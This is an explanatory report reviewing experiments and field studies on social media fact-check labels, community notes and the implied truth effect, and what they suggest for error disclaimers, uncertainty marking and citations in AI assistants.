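# What research on social media fact-check labels implies for AI assistants

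## Labels on social media and their counterparts in AI assistants

A fact-check label is a notice on a social media post saying that someone has judged the post false or disputed. Facebook began attaching such labels in December 2016, and other companies followed with similar features, including screens that cover a post, boxes of background information and corrections written by users. Researchers have since run many experiments on how these features affect belief and sharing. *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (Martel and Rand, 2023) reviews that work and concludes that labels reduce both belief in false posts and their spread, by an amount that depends on how the platform implements the label and what the post contains.

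AI assistants, meaning conversational programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now carry warnings too. A line near the input box tells users that the program can make mistakes. Assistants also mark parts of some answers as less reliable, and many answers include links. Designers of these features can draw on a decade of platform research, but nearly all of it concerns companies' comments on other people's posts, whereas an assistant's warnings are mostly about its own text. Researchers have tested some of these features directly on assistants. For the rest, the only evidence is inferred from research on platforms, and those inferences may not hold for assistants.

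### Four devices on platforms

The fact-check label is the simplest of them. *Addressing Hoaxes and Fake News* (Mosseri, 2016) announced a version in which outside fact-checking organisations reviewed stories that users had reported. If they found a story fake, Facebook flagged it as "disputed" and linked to the article explaining why. In March 2017, users who tried to link to one story got a red alert that the fact-checking site Snopes and the Associated Press disputed it (Fortune, 2017). This kind of label is a specific warning because it concerns one identified item, whereas a general warning tells people that some unspecified content may be false.

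An interstitial is a screen that covers content or interrupts an action until the user clicks through. Instagram's 2019 pop-up, for example, appeared when someone tried to share a post that fact-checkers had debunked. A platform can show the same verdict in both a label and an interstitial. Facebook has done this since 2016, when it put one warning on the story and another that appeared when users tried to share it.

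An information panel gives context or links to an authority without judging the content beside it. For example, a YouTube video about the moon landing may have a short background text below it from an outside partner, with a link to the partner's site. According to YouTube's *Topical context in information panel*, the panel appears whatever opinion the video expresses, and users can switch it off for that topic. Science Feedback's *Use of information panels on YouTube videos containing misinformation* concluded that a hoax video and a reliable documentary therefore get the same panel. Science Feedback also noted more than four billion panel impressions in the EU in the first half of 2023, so the panel is probably one of the most widely seen labels.

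YouTube also has a hybrid, a fact-check panel at the top of search results that shows an independent fact-checker's article when one exists for the claim in the search. This panel does carry a verdict, but on the claim rather than on any one video.

A community note is a correction that users write and rate and the platform shows under a post. Meta's *Community Notes* describes the procedure on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. A contributor writes up to 500 characters and must include a link to a source. Other contributors rate the note "helpful" or "not helpful", and a person's ratings start to count after the tenth. Meta publishes the note only if enough contributors who have usually disagreed in past ratings agree that it is helpful. Readers then see the line "People added a community note", as Social Media Today reported, and can tap it to read the note.

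On Facebook, a "false" verdict added a label to a post and also pushed the post down in people's feeds. The company estimated in 2017 that articles rated false typically lost 80 percent of their traffic. Community notes on Meta's platforms do not affect a post's reach. A drop in the circulation of labelled posts on the live platform therefore reflects both the label and the demotion. Experiments that show people posts with and without a label isolate the effect of the label, which is the part that has a counterpart in an AI assistant.

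### From the "disputed" flag to community notes

In December 2017, Facebook announced that it would drop its first flag after a year and show related articles next to false stories instead (Lyons, 2017, *Replacing Disputed Flags With Related Articles*). Lyons gave two reasons for the change. Academic research suggested that a red flag might entrench the belief it was meant to weaken (a backfire effect), and Facebook's own tests had found fewer shares with related articles than with the flag. Lyons gave no figures for those tests.

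YouTube's labels provided context from the start. In 2018, it introduced information panels that linked to Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica on topics prone to misinformation, as TweakTown recounted. Its fact-check panels began in Brazil and India in 2019 and reached the United States in April 2020, according to 9to5Google (2020).

Within three years, Facebook's fact-check labels went from a hedged verdict to no verdict, and then to a direct one in 2019. *Helping to Protect the 2020 US Elections* (Rosen, Harbath and colleagues, 2019) announced the Instagram pop-up and more prominent labels on top of false and partly false photos and videos. Nieman Lab's *Facebook is just gonna come out and start calling fake news fake* (2019) contrasted the new wording, "False Information", with the older "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers".

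Twitter, now X, started its community notes programme in 2021. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) described the programme's purpose as reaching people who would dismiss an official correction or never see it. On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would adopt the model and end third-party fact-checking in the United States. PBS reported that the company said expert fact-checkers had their own biases and too much content ended up under review. New fact-check labels stopped appearing in the US that April. Mosseri had written in 2016 that Facebook could not become an arbiter of truth and would therefore use fact-checkers. Meta's current page uses the same phrase to justify moving away from them.

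In late 2026 the main platforms run different systems, and Meta runs two. Its US users see community notes and no new fact-check labels. Elsewhere its fact-checking programme continues. However, the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation, cited media reports that the fact-checkers' contracts for 2026 came with less money (*Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, March 2026). On 9 September 2026 Meta began testing notes in sixteen Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America. People there can sign up as contributors, but no notes are public yet and fact-checkers continue their work. Meta hopes that notes will eventually replace them. The Board objected that notes often rely on fact-checkers' work, according to the Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). That report came from the news agency AFP, which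 is one of Meta's fact-checking partners.

X relies on community notes, and software now writes most of the notes that readers see. DiResta (2026) reported in *Briefing* that six AI accounts run by X wrote 55 percent of the notes rated helpful in September 2026. Human raters still decide which notes appear. They approve about 9 percent of the notes from X's accounts, a rate similar to that of other leading AI writers and lower than that of some of the most prolific human writers. YouTube continues to show its topical panels.

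The reach of these systems is disputed because the available counts measure different things. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) compares the roughly 50,000 notes published in the US over a year and a half with the 49 million pieces of content that carried a fact-check label in the EU in 2025. Mündges argues that the most likely reason for the gap is that Meta's software copied each label to every duplicate of a debunked claim, while each note must be approved separately. Meta describes a way to copy notes to near-identical posts, but contributors must agree to it. The company also says that notes now appear on twice as many US posts per day as fact-checks used to.

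Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, measured what share of the posts that AFP's US bureau had debunked since April 2025 also carried a note. The share was 3.0 percent on Instagram and 20.5 percent on X. AFP's choices are not a random sample of false posts, so these figures do not measure coverage, the share of all items that anyone has checked. They do show that note-writers and professional fact-checkers pick different targets.

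### What assistants show their users

The most common counterpart to fact-check labels in AI assistants is the standing disclaimer, a general warning that always appears in the interface. In 2025, ChatGPT's read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Claude and Gemini had similar ones. The disclaimer is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

Uncertainty marking is wording or highlighting that shows which parts of an answer are less reliable. It is usually a hedge in ordinary prose, such as a note that a date may be off by a year. Google tried a visual form in 2023 in Bard, the assistant it later renamed Gemini. Users could press a button to check the statements in an answer against Google Search. Bard then coloured statements green where the search found similar content and orange where it found differing content or nothing relevant.

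Citations spread as assistants gained web search, and by 2025 ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could all attach links to their claims. Assistants have used panels and official links mainly for elections. Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic had Claude show a pop-up offering to send people with voting questions to TurboVote, a non-partisan information site, and OpenAI had ChatGPT direct people with certain questions about voting procedure to CanIVote.org.

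| Device in an assistant | What the user sees | What it passes judgment on | Nearest platform device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | A permanent line saying that the assistant can make mistakes | Everything the assistant writes, without distinction | General warning |
| Uncertainty marking | A hedge on one claim, or a coloured highlight over it | One passage of the assistant's own answer | Fact-check label |
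| Citation | A link beside a claim | Nothing; it offers a way to check | The source link inside a community note |
| Correction of a false premise | A reply to "Who filmed the fake moon landing?" that begins by saying the landing was real | The user's claim | Fact-check label or community note |
| Pop-up panel | A box that opens when a conversation touches a sensitive topic, such as voting | Usually nothing | Interstitial if the user must click to go on, otherwise information panel |
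| Link to an official source | An answer that refers the user to an election authority or health agency | Nothing | Information panel |

An assistant's correction of a user's false premise is the loosest match. Like a fact-check label, it rejects a specific claim, but the user who reads it also made the claim, whereas most people who read a label on social media are bystanders.

### How studies measure success

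Most experiments on labels measure belief. Participants see a series of headlines or posts, some with a warning, and rate how accurate each one is, typically on a scale of four to seven points. The warning effect is how much a warning reduces belief in an item or sharing of it. Ratings are easy to collect, which is one reason they are popular, but they are self-reports. In their review, *Evaluation Metrics for Misinformation Warning Interventions*, Zubairu, Abdou and Matrawy (2025) also pointed out that trust measures in general cannot separate distrust of the post from distrust of the warning.

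A warning could lower belief in false items by making people doubt everything, so researchers also report discernment, the gap between belief in true items and belief in false ones. If readers rate true headlines at 3.0 on a four-point scale and false ones at 2.2, the gap is 0.8. A warning that lowers the rating of false headlines to 1.9 and leaves true ones unchanged widens the gap to 1.1. If the rating of true headlines also falls by 0.3, the gap is still 0.8, and readers have become more sceptical without getting better at telling true from false. *Countering Misinformation*, a review of several kinds of intervention, described lower trust in real news as a fairly common side effect, and its examples included one experiment with warning labels.

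Researchers measure sharing in two ways that are easy to confuse. Sharing intention is what people say they would do, for instance by choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no" under each post. Actual sharing is what they do on a live platform. Intentions may not match real behaviour, as Zubairu and colleagues noted, while real shares depend on much besides the warning. Some studies instead count clicks on the warning, which shows that people noticed it but gives little evidence of whether they changed their minds.

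Studies of assistants usually look at overreliance, which means accepting or acting on an assistant's wrong answer. Typically, participants answer questions with the assistant's help, and the researchers know which of its answers contain errors. If the assistant is wrong on eight questions and a participant adopts six of the wrong answers, that person's overreliance is 75 percent. Researchers also need to measure the share of correct answers that people reject. Otherwise, a disclaimer that made users reject correct and wrong answers alike would look like a success.

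To compare experiments that use different scales, researchers convert results into a standardised effect size, most often Cohen's *d*. It is the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average:

*d* = (average with the warning − average without it) / standard deviation

If belief falls from 2.4 to 2.1 and the standard deviation is 0.9, *d* is −0.33, though papers often drop the minus sign. By rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In a meta-analysis of training that prepares people to resist persuasion, the average was 0.43, which *Countering Misinformation* called moderate. If answers follow a bell curve with equal spread in both groups, a *d* of 0.43 means that the average treated person lies beyond about 67 percent of untreated people.

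A *d* measures a difference in standard deviations, not the percentage of people persuaded, so it depends on how much responses vary. A fall of 0.3 points gives a *d* of 0.33 if the standard deviation is 0.9, but 0.5 if it is 0.6. Results for sharing and overreliance are often given as percentages, which can be absolute or relative. A fall in sharing from 10 to 8 percent may be reported as a drop of two percentage points or of 20 percent.

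### Where a platform and an assistant differ

Four differences decide whether a finding about labels carries over.

1. The assistant wrote the text. Facebook could label, demote or remove a user's post but could hardly rewrite it. An assistant can correct a doubtful sentence or leave it out before anyone reads it, so a label is only one of its options.
2. An assistant can check everything it says. Fact-checkers and note-writers get to some posts and never to others, whereas a developer can have the same check run on every sentence of every answer.
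3. An assistant's answer goes to one person, usually in private. A label on a post is public, and the author, the author's friends and strangers can all see it.
4. The user can question an assistant in return. Someone who doubts a label can click through to an article. Someone who doubts an assistant's correction can ask for the reason, object to it and get a reply.

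## How much a warning on a false post lowers belief and sharing

In experiments, a fact-check label on a false headline lowers both belief in it and people's stated willingness to share it by about a quarter. These figures come mainly from Martel and Rand's *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024), which pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants.

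### Belief and sharing in 21 experiments

In the experiments described in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024), each participant saw 12 to 36 headlines, some true and some false. The researchers randomly assigned people to see either no labels or labels on most of the false headlines. In ten of the experiments, they asked people how accurate each headline was, and in eleven, they asked how likely people would be to share it. They used the same design in sixteen of the experiments, across eight recruitment services, so the result probably doesn't depend on one pool of survey-takers.

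Warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6 percent and willingness to share them by 24.7 percent, relative to the group without labels. If people in that group believed 40 percent of the false headlines, people who saw labels would believe about 29 percent, so most of the belief would remain.

Martel and Rand mainly wanted to know whether labels work on people who distrust fact-checkers. They measured trust with eight questions and found that Republicans trusted fact-checkers less than Democrats did. Among the most distrustful participants, labels still cut belief by 12.9 percent and sharing by 16.7 percent. MIT Sloan's *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024) quotes Rand saying the team "saw no evidence of any backfire effect", even among the participants furthest to the right.

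Distrust therefore reduced the labels' effect on belief by more than half, but their effect on sharing by only about a third. This fits one of the researchers' explanations, which is that sharing something marked false can damage a person's reputation. Even someone who thinks the fact-checker is wrong then has a reason not to share it. But different people answered the belief and sharing questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

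Results vary between experiments. Bingbing Zhang tested two kinds of Twitter label on misinformation about immigration and found no direct effect on how credible people found the post or whether they intended to share it. The labels' effect depended on whether the post conflicted with the reader's worldview.

### What makes a label stronger or weaker

Martel and Rand's 2023 review covers a wider set of designs. Maldita.es' *Fact-checking works* (2024) reports that the review found reductions of 13 to 35 percent in belief and 25 to 46 percent in sharing. Maldita.es is a Spanish fact-checking organisation that takes part in Meta's programme, so it has an interest in showing that labels work. However, the 2024 results for belief fall within the range it reports, and those for sharing are at the bottom of the range.

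Blunt wording makes a warning slightly more effective. In an experiment by Clayton and colleagues, "rated false" worked somewhat better than "disputed", though Grady, Ditto and Loftus described the gain as small in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (2021).

Explanation seems to matter more. According to Maldita.es, the review found that specific labels with reasons worked better than bare ones, particularly when they came with a full debunking. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts. On the misleading posts, some participants saw a bare flag and others saw a community note explaining what was wrong. People on both sides of politics trusted the notes more, and the notes also made them better at identifying misleading posts. The extra trust came mainly from the explanation rather than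 from greater faith in the community as a fact-checker.

People also have to notice a label for it to work. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (Kaiser, Wei and colleagues, 2020) found that people doing a simulated search task routinely ignored warnings placed beside the content but noticed ones that interrupted them. In Grady and colleagues' survey, however, a screen that covered a false headline did not reduce initial belief significantly more than a box underneath it. Participants in that survey had to look at and rate every headline, which probably made the box hard to miss. People scrolling through a feed give labels much less attention.

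### Timing and fading

Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, tested when a verdict should appear and how much of its effect lasts. In two experiments, 2,683 people rated 36 headlines, half of them true, on a four-point scale. One group saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, a second saw it alongside the headline, and a third saw it just after giving a rating. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

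People who saw the tags after the headlines misclassified 25.3 percent fewer headlines than the control group, and those who saw them alongside the headlines misclassified 8.6 percent fewer. Tags shown before the headlines raised errors by 6.6 percent in the first experiment and lowered them by 5.7 percent in the second. The researchers think that a verdict given after a guess works like feedback on a quiz, and that people remember it better.

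Most of the advantage of showing tags after the headline came from true headlines that people had seen tagged as true, and fact-check labels don't mark true posts. For false headlines alone, tags shown afterwards lowered belief by 0.12 points and tags shown alongside lowered it by 0.08, a difference that was not statistically significant. So a warning on a false post still had a small effect after a week, and it mattered little whether the warning came with the post or just after it.

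Grady and colleagues tested warnings in two sessions two weeks apart, and 418 participants completed both. Participants saw fifteen headlines, including three that Grady had made up. One group had to click through a warning screen before each false headline, a second saw a warning box under it, and a third learned that it was false only after rating it. The third group's first ratings therefore measure belief without a warning. On a five-point scale, initial belief was lower in the warning-screen group than in the third group, by 1.28 points for stories that suited the reader's politics and by 0.73 points for those that didn't.

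When the same stories came back two weeks later without warnings, much of that gain had gone. All three groups gave them moderate ratings, and people again favoured the stories that suited their side. On average, participants judged 1.36 of the three invented stories to be true. Some effect may have remained, because every participant had by then learned that the stories were false, which left no unwarned group for comparison. The covering screen did slightly better than the box at this point, but tags shown beforehand did worst in Brashier and colleagues' experiments, so the best order for a lasting effect is unsettled.

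Both papers attribute the fading to memory. People store the claim and the correction together, but their memory of the correction fades first, or they stop connecting it with the claim. This is a form of continued influence, in which a claim keeps affecting people's judgment after they have been told it is false.

### Community notes and reposts on X

The experiments recorded only sharing intentions, but X publishes its community notes data, so researchers can measure actual sharing there. They still have to estimate how a post would have spread without its note, which is difficult. Most posts spread quickly and then fade even without a note, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the note's effect.

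Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, addressed this with synthetic controls. A synthetic control is an artificial twin, built in this case from posts for which contributors had proposed notes that X never attached. In outline, the method works like this:

1. Take a post that received a note ten hours after it went up, and trace its reposts over those ten hours.
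2. Find a weighted mix of posts without notes that follows the same curve, for instance 60 percent of post A and 40 percent of post B.
3. Follow that mix after the tenth hour. It estimates how the first post would have spread without a note.
4. Subtract the mix from what really happened:

effect at hour *t* = reposts of the noted post − (0.6 × reposts of A + 0.4 × reposts of B)

Someone had also proposed notes for the comparison posts, so they are a better match than ordinary posts for the posts that displayed notes. The two groups may still differ, because raters may have rejected some of the proposed notes for posts that weren't clearly false.

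Slaughter and colleagues first estimated that a note cut later reposts by about 46 percent and later likes by about 44 percent. They have since corrected the published article and revised the paper in March 2026, so these figures are best treated as approximate. The effect depended heavily on how quickly a note appeared, and notes that appeared after about 48 hours had almost no effect.

Data from the larger study, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026), explain why. Among posts that received a visible note, half of the reposts in the first 36 hours came within 6.25 hours on average. The median note appeared after 18.1 hours. If the number of reposts still to come halved every 6.25 hours, about 13 percent would remain when the median note appeared, and about half of one percent after 48 hours. A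 note that appeared at 48 hours would then prevent almost none of the reposts, even if it stopped all further sharing.

Late notes also reduce subsequent sharing by less. An earlier version of the study, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024), found that notes shown four to eight hours after posting reduced subsequent reposts by 68.0 percent, compared with 46.1 percent for notes shown after 20 to 24 hours.

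Chuai and colleagues started from 237,180 cascades, a cascade being a post together with its reposts. Only 36,082 of the posts had a note that ordinary users could see. The researchers paired noted posts with similar ones that had no visible note, matching on features such as follower numbers, topic and sentiment. They then used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in reposts after the note appeared with the change in the matched posts over the same hours. Their model produces a coefficient β on a logarithmic scale, which converts into a percentage change like this:

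effect = *e*^β − 1

The study's main result is that notes cut subsequent reposts by 61.2 percent. The reduction was 36.3 percent in the first hour and 67.4 percent in the twelfth. Left-leaning and right-leaning users responded almost identically. The effect was smaller for posts from accounts with many followers, for political and health topics, and among people who had interacted with the post's author before.

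Part of the gap between 46 and 61 percent probably comes from when the posts appeared. Slaughter and colleagues studied posts from 2023, while Chuai and colleagues' sample runs from October 2022 to June 2024. In the 2024 version of the study, the effect grew from 24.5 percent for posts from the programme's first month to 70.5 percent by the end, so a sample with more late posts will give a higher average. The methods also differ, as one study uses a synthetic control that imitates each post's own curve and the other uses matching based on the traits of posts and accounts.

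Chuai and colleagues estimate that notes reduced a post's total reposts, including those made before the note appeared, by 14.9 percent on average. They estimate that the reduction would have been 52.3 percent if every note had appeared two hours after posting. In an earlier study, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2024), Chuai, Tian and colleagues found no significant fall in engagement with misleading posts across the platform after the launch, which they also attributed to slow notes.

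Reposts on X fell by 61.2 percent, much more than the 24.7 percent in the experiments. Chuai and colleagues attribute the fall on X to users' behaviour, because X's published algorithm does not demote noted posts. But a person who decides not to repost also keeps the post from followers who might have passed it on, and these losses build up over the following hours. Individual readers' willingness to share therefore probably fell by less than 61.2 percent.

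Notes also made authors more likely to delete the post, raising the odds by 94.3 percent. Authors seem to react to the one post without changing their habits, since *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no measurable drop in corrected users' later misleading posts.

There is less evidence on professional fact-checks in the field. In a working paper from December 2025, Cage, Gallo and colleagues followed editorial meetings at AFP for 18 months and compared stories that its fact-checkers took up with similar ones they left aside. Fact-checks reduced the reach of false stories on Facebook, and some of the reduction may have come from users rather than from Facebook demoting the posts, according to Indicator's *An 18 month study found that fact checking on Facebook reduced engagement*. Internal Meta data cited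 by Chuai and colleagues suggest a much smaller effect for labels alone, a fall of about 8 percent in total sharing of false election posts.

### From one labelled post to a whole platform

Field evidence makes the experiments' results on sharing somewhat more credible, since real users also share less when they see a warning. Meta has reported figures for the screen that appears when someone tries to share a debunked post. According to a 2024 summary by Maldita.es, 37 percent of European Facebook users who saw it decided not to share. A later version of the summary gives 53 percent or more for Facebook and Instagram. Neither figure has a comparison group, and some people would abandon a post after any interruption.

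A harder problem is that the experiments labelled most of the false headlines, and no platform comes close to doing that. Chuai and colleagues' data from X covered only posts that someone had already tried to correct, and about 15 percent of those ever carried a visible note. Suppose labels reach one false post in ten and reduce belief in it by 27.6 percent. If people initially believed all the false posts equally, total belief in them would fall by less than 3 percent, before counting any effect on the posts without labels.

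Brashier and colleagues also showed people as many false headlines as true ones, whereas true headlines far outnumber false ones on social media. They suggest that rarer warnings might be more surprising and so easier to remember. But they note that people who scroll without judging what they read may form only a weak first impression, which would make a later correction less effective.

### What carries over to an assistant

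None of these studies tested an assistant, so what follows is inference. The closest match is a user who pastes in a viral post and asks whether it is true, because the assistant is then judging someone else's claim, as a fact-checker does. If it says the post is false, a reasonable starting estimate is that belief falls by roughly a quarter. The fall could be larger, because the user asked for the verdict and the assistant can give reasons at any length, and Drolsbach and colleagues' results favour reasons over a bare "false". It could be smaller if the post came from someone the user already trusts, as notes on X were less effective among people who had dealt with the post's author before.

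The estimated effect of warnings on false posts is a much weaker guide to how readers respond when an assistant warns about its own text. A reader can accept a fact-checker's verdict and think less of whoever wrote the post. When the assistant wrote both the error and the warning, a reader who trusts it less because of the error may also doubt the warning.

The figures for sharing, including the 61.2 percent from X, are a poor basis for predicting what a warning from an assistant will do in a private chat. Nobody else is watching, so the user has no reputation to protect, and there is no chain of reposts to cut short. Sharing does matter when the user is deciding whether to forward a message or wants help writing a post, and a warning at that moment might prevent some of it.

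Assistants have their clearest advantage in timing. On X, reposts fall by 61.2 percent after a note appears, but total reposts fall by only 14.9 percent, mainly because of the delay before the note appears. An assistant can put the warning in the same reply as the claim, so there is no period when the claim circulates without it. A user who brings the claim to the assistant, however, has already read it somewhere else.

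The effect of an assistant's warning is also likely to fade. A user who sees the claim again two weeks later will probably see it without the warning, as Grady and colleagues' participants did with the invented stories. Brashier and colleagues' results suggest that assistants could try asking users for their own guess before giving the verdict, though the evidence that this helps people remember is much stronger for true claims than for false ones.

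## What readers infer when a label is missing (the implied truth effect)

Most false posts never get a label, because checking a claim takes far longer than making one up. A reader who knows that a platform labels false posts may therefore take a missing label as a sign that someone has checked the post and found it true. Each label would then lower belief in the labelled post but slightly raise belief in unlabelled ones. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) named this rise and measured it in two experiments. The rise was about a third as large as the drop in belief in labelled posts. Later studies have had mixed results, but even a small rise could outweigh the benefit of labels if it applies to many more posts than the labels do.

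### Why a missing label is evidence

Pennycook and colleagues first used a mathematical model to show that the effect doesn't require any mistake in reasoning. The reader in the model starts with beliefs about how likely a headline is to be true, how likely fact-checkers are to have checked it, and how likely they are to have got it wrong if they did. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, then determines what the reader should conclude from a label or the lack of one.

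The calculation is simplest with odds. A probability of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1, and a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, a reader updates the odds that a headline is true by multiplying them by the probability of the evidence if the headline is true, divided by its probability if the headline is false. Let *c* be coverage (the share of headlines checked), and let *e* be the error rate (the share of checked headlines that get the wrong verdict).

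1. A true headline gets a warning only if someone checks it and gets it wrong, which has a probability of *ce*. So it stays unlabelled with probability 1 − *ce*.
2. A false headline gets a warning if someone checks it and gets it right, which has a probability of *c*(1 − *e*). So it stays unlabelled with probability 1 − *c*(1 − *e*).
3. Dividing the first result by the second gives the multiplier for a missing label:

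multiplier = (1 − *ce*) / (1 − *c*(1 − *e*))

The multiplier is above 1 as long as fact-checkers check some headlines and are right more than half the time. A missing label should then raise any reader's belief in the headline, unless the reader was already certain.

Suppose a reader gives a headline a 0.5 chance of being true and thinks fact-checkers are wrong 10 percent of the time. If fact-checkers check half of all headlines, a missing label multiplies the odds that a headline is true by 0.95 / 0.55, or about 1.73, and belief should rise to 0.63. If they check only a tenth, the multiplier is 0.99 / 0.91, or about 1.09, and belief should rise to 0.52. A missing label therefore means little unless fact-checkers check a large share of headlines. A warning is strong evidence whatever share they check, and should lower belief to 0.10, because the reader then knows that someone checked the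 headline.

The model also suggests that putting "true" tags on headlines that fact-checkers have verified would remove the implied truth effect. Every checked headline would then have a tag, so a missing tag would mean only that nobody had checked the headline. True and false headlines would both go unchecked with probability 1 − *c*, so the multiplier would be (1 − *c*) / (1 − *c*) = 1, and belief in an untagged headline should not change.

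A missing tag tells readers nothing only if fact-checkers are equally likely to check true and false headlines, and in practice they look for suspicious ones. If they check 60 percent of false headlines but only 20 percent of true ones, then 40 percent of false headlines and 80 percent of true ones have no tag. A missing tag therefore doubles the odds that a headline is true (0.8 / 0.4 = 2), which makes it a fairly good sign even though no one has checked the headline.

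Drawing this inference doesn't make readers more deceived on average if they know what share of headlines is checked and how often the checks are wrong. In the example where half of headlines are checked, 45 percent of false headlines get a warning, and belief in them falls to 0.10. Belief in the other 55 percent rises to 0.63. Average belief in false headlines therefore falls from 0.50 to 0.39.

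Labels can do harm when readers overestimate how many headlines are checked. Suppose the reader still thinks that fact-checkers check half of all headlines, but they really check a tenth. Only 9 percent of false headlines then get a warning, and the reader gives each of the others a 0.63 chance of being true. The reader's average belief in false headlines rises from 0.50 without labels to 0.59 with them.

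### Two experiments with headlines

In the summer of 2017, Pennycook and colleagues recruited 5,271 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person rated the accuracy of 24 political headlines, 12 true and 12 false, laid out like Facebook posts. The control group saw no labels, while the other group saw Facebook's label at the time, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", on six of the false headlines. The researchers converted the four-point ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

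Average belief in false headlines was 0.220 in the control group. In the group that saw labels on some false headlines, it was 0.187 for those with a label and 0.229 for those without. Average belief in true headlines, none of which had a label, was 0.530 in the control group and 0.542 in the group that saw labels. In the main statistical model, belief was 0.032 lower for labeled headlines and 0.011 higher for unlabeled ones than in the control group, and both differences were statistically significant. The increase for unlabeled headlines did not differ detectably between true and false headlines or between supporters of different parties.

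The label lowered belief more for false headlines that suited the reader's politics, by about 0.043, than for those that didn't, by about 0.022. (These figures follow the paper's regression table, because its text seems to swap the two averages for uncongenial headlines.)

The researchers also asked some of the people who had seen labels what they thought a missing label meant. Only about half correctly said that nobody had checked the headline yet. Another 21.5 percent said fact-checkers had verified it, and 28.3 percent gave some other answer.

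The second experiment, in February 2019, measured sharing and used a more obvious warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants all had social media accounts and were willing to share political content. Each saw 32 headlines, half true, and said whether they would consider sharing each one on Facebook. The researchers told everyone that Snopes had checked 75 percent of the headlines. One group saw no stamps. A second saw "FALSE" on 12 of the 16 false headlines, and a third also saw "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true ones.

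| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

The "FALSE" stamp nearly halved people's willingness to share the headlines that carried it. Willingness to share unstamped headlines rose by 6.4 percentage points for false headlines and 3.6 points for true ones. Leaving true headlines unstamped while others were marked "FALSE" increased willingness to share them about as much as a "TRUE" stamp did.

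Adding "TRUE" stamps removed the implied truth effect, as the model predicted. It even slightly reversed the effect, making people less willing to share unstamped headlines than when there were no stamps at all. Pennycook and colleagues take this as a sign that sharing depends on more than whether people think a headline is accurate. A drawback is that the reversal applied to unstamped true headlines as well as false ones.

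People's answers about the missing stamps fit the same explanation. In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3 percent said fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, even though the instructions said these headlines could be unchecked. In the group that saw both stamps, only 16.0 percent said they had been verified.

Participants had good reason to put more trust in unlabelled headlines. In the first experiment, 12 of the 18 unlabelled headlines were true, or 67 percent, compared with half of all headlines. In the second, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true in the group with only "FALSE" stamps, or 80 percent. The formula gives the same figures for coverage of 0.5 and 0.75 if fact-checkers make no errors. The 0.011 rise in accuracy ratings is tiny by comparison. The comparison is rough, because an accuracy rating isn't a probability and participants in the first experiment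 didn't know the coverage. The researchers also point out that many of those participants may not have noticed Facebook's small label.

These experiments are good evidence that people draw the inference, but they don't show that it misleads people on a real platform. Real platforms label a much smaller share of false posts than the half or three quarters labeled in the experiments, so a missing label should carry much less weight there.

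### Corrections written by other users

If the effect comes from believing that someone checks posts systematically, it should be weak or absent when corrections come from ordinary users, because readers don't expect strangers to correct every false post. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (Altay, Andı and colleagues, 2025) tested such corrections on 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, using data from March 2021. Participants saw nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. In two of the three groups, four of the false posts had a short comment from another user calling them false. In one of these two groups, the comment also linked to a news organisation's fact-check.

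The corrections had no statistically significant effect on belief in the two uncorrected false posts. On a scale from 0 to 3, belief in them was 0.04 points higher when the corrections were plain comments and 0.06 points lower when they included links. Belief in true posts hardly changed, and the corrections had no significant effect on willingness to share uncorrected posts.

This fits the explanation, but it's weak evidence against an implied truth effect in general. The corrections themselves lowered belief and sharing by only 0.01 to 0.17 points, depending on the country and the type of comment. A third of the largest reduction would be less than 0.06 points. The estimate for plain comments has a margin of error of roughly 0.07 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect that small. The rise for unlabelled false headlines in Pennycook and colleagues' first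 experiment comes to about 0.03 points on the same scale.

### Labels for AI-generated content

Most of the newer evidence comes from labels that mark a picture or text as made with AI. These labels identify where the content came from, not whether the accompanying claim is true. When a label is missing, people may therefore infer that a picture is a real photograph, or that the claim beside it is true. The first inference is often sound, but the second usually isn't.

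Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested the first inference on 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each person saw twelve posts, six with authentic photographs and six with pictures made or altered with AI. In two of the three groups, three of the AI pictures carried a label, "AI-generated" in one group and "Misleading" in the other. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened, and the researchers put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

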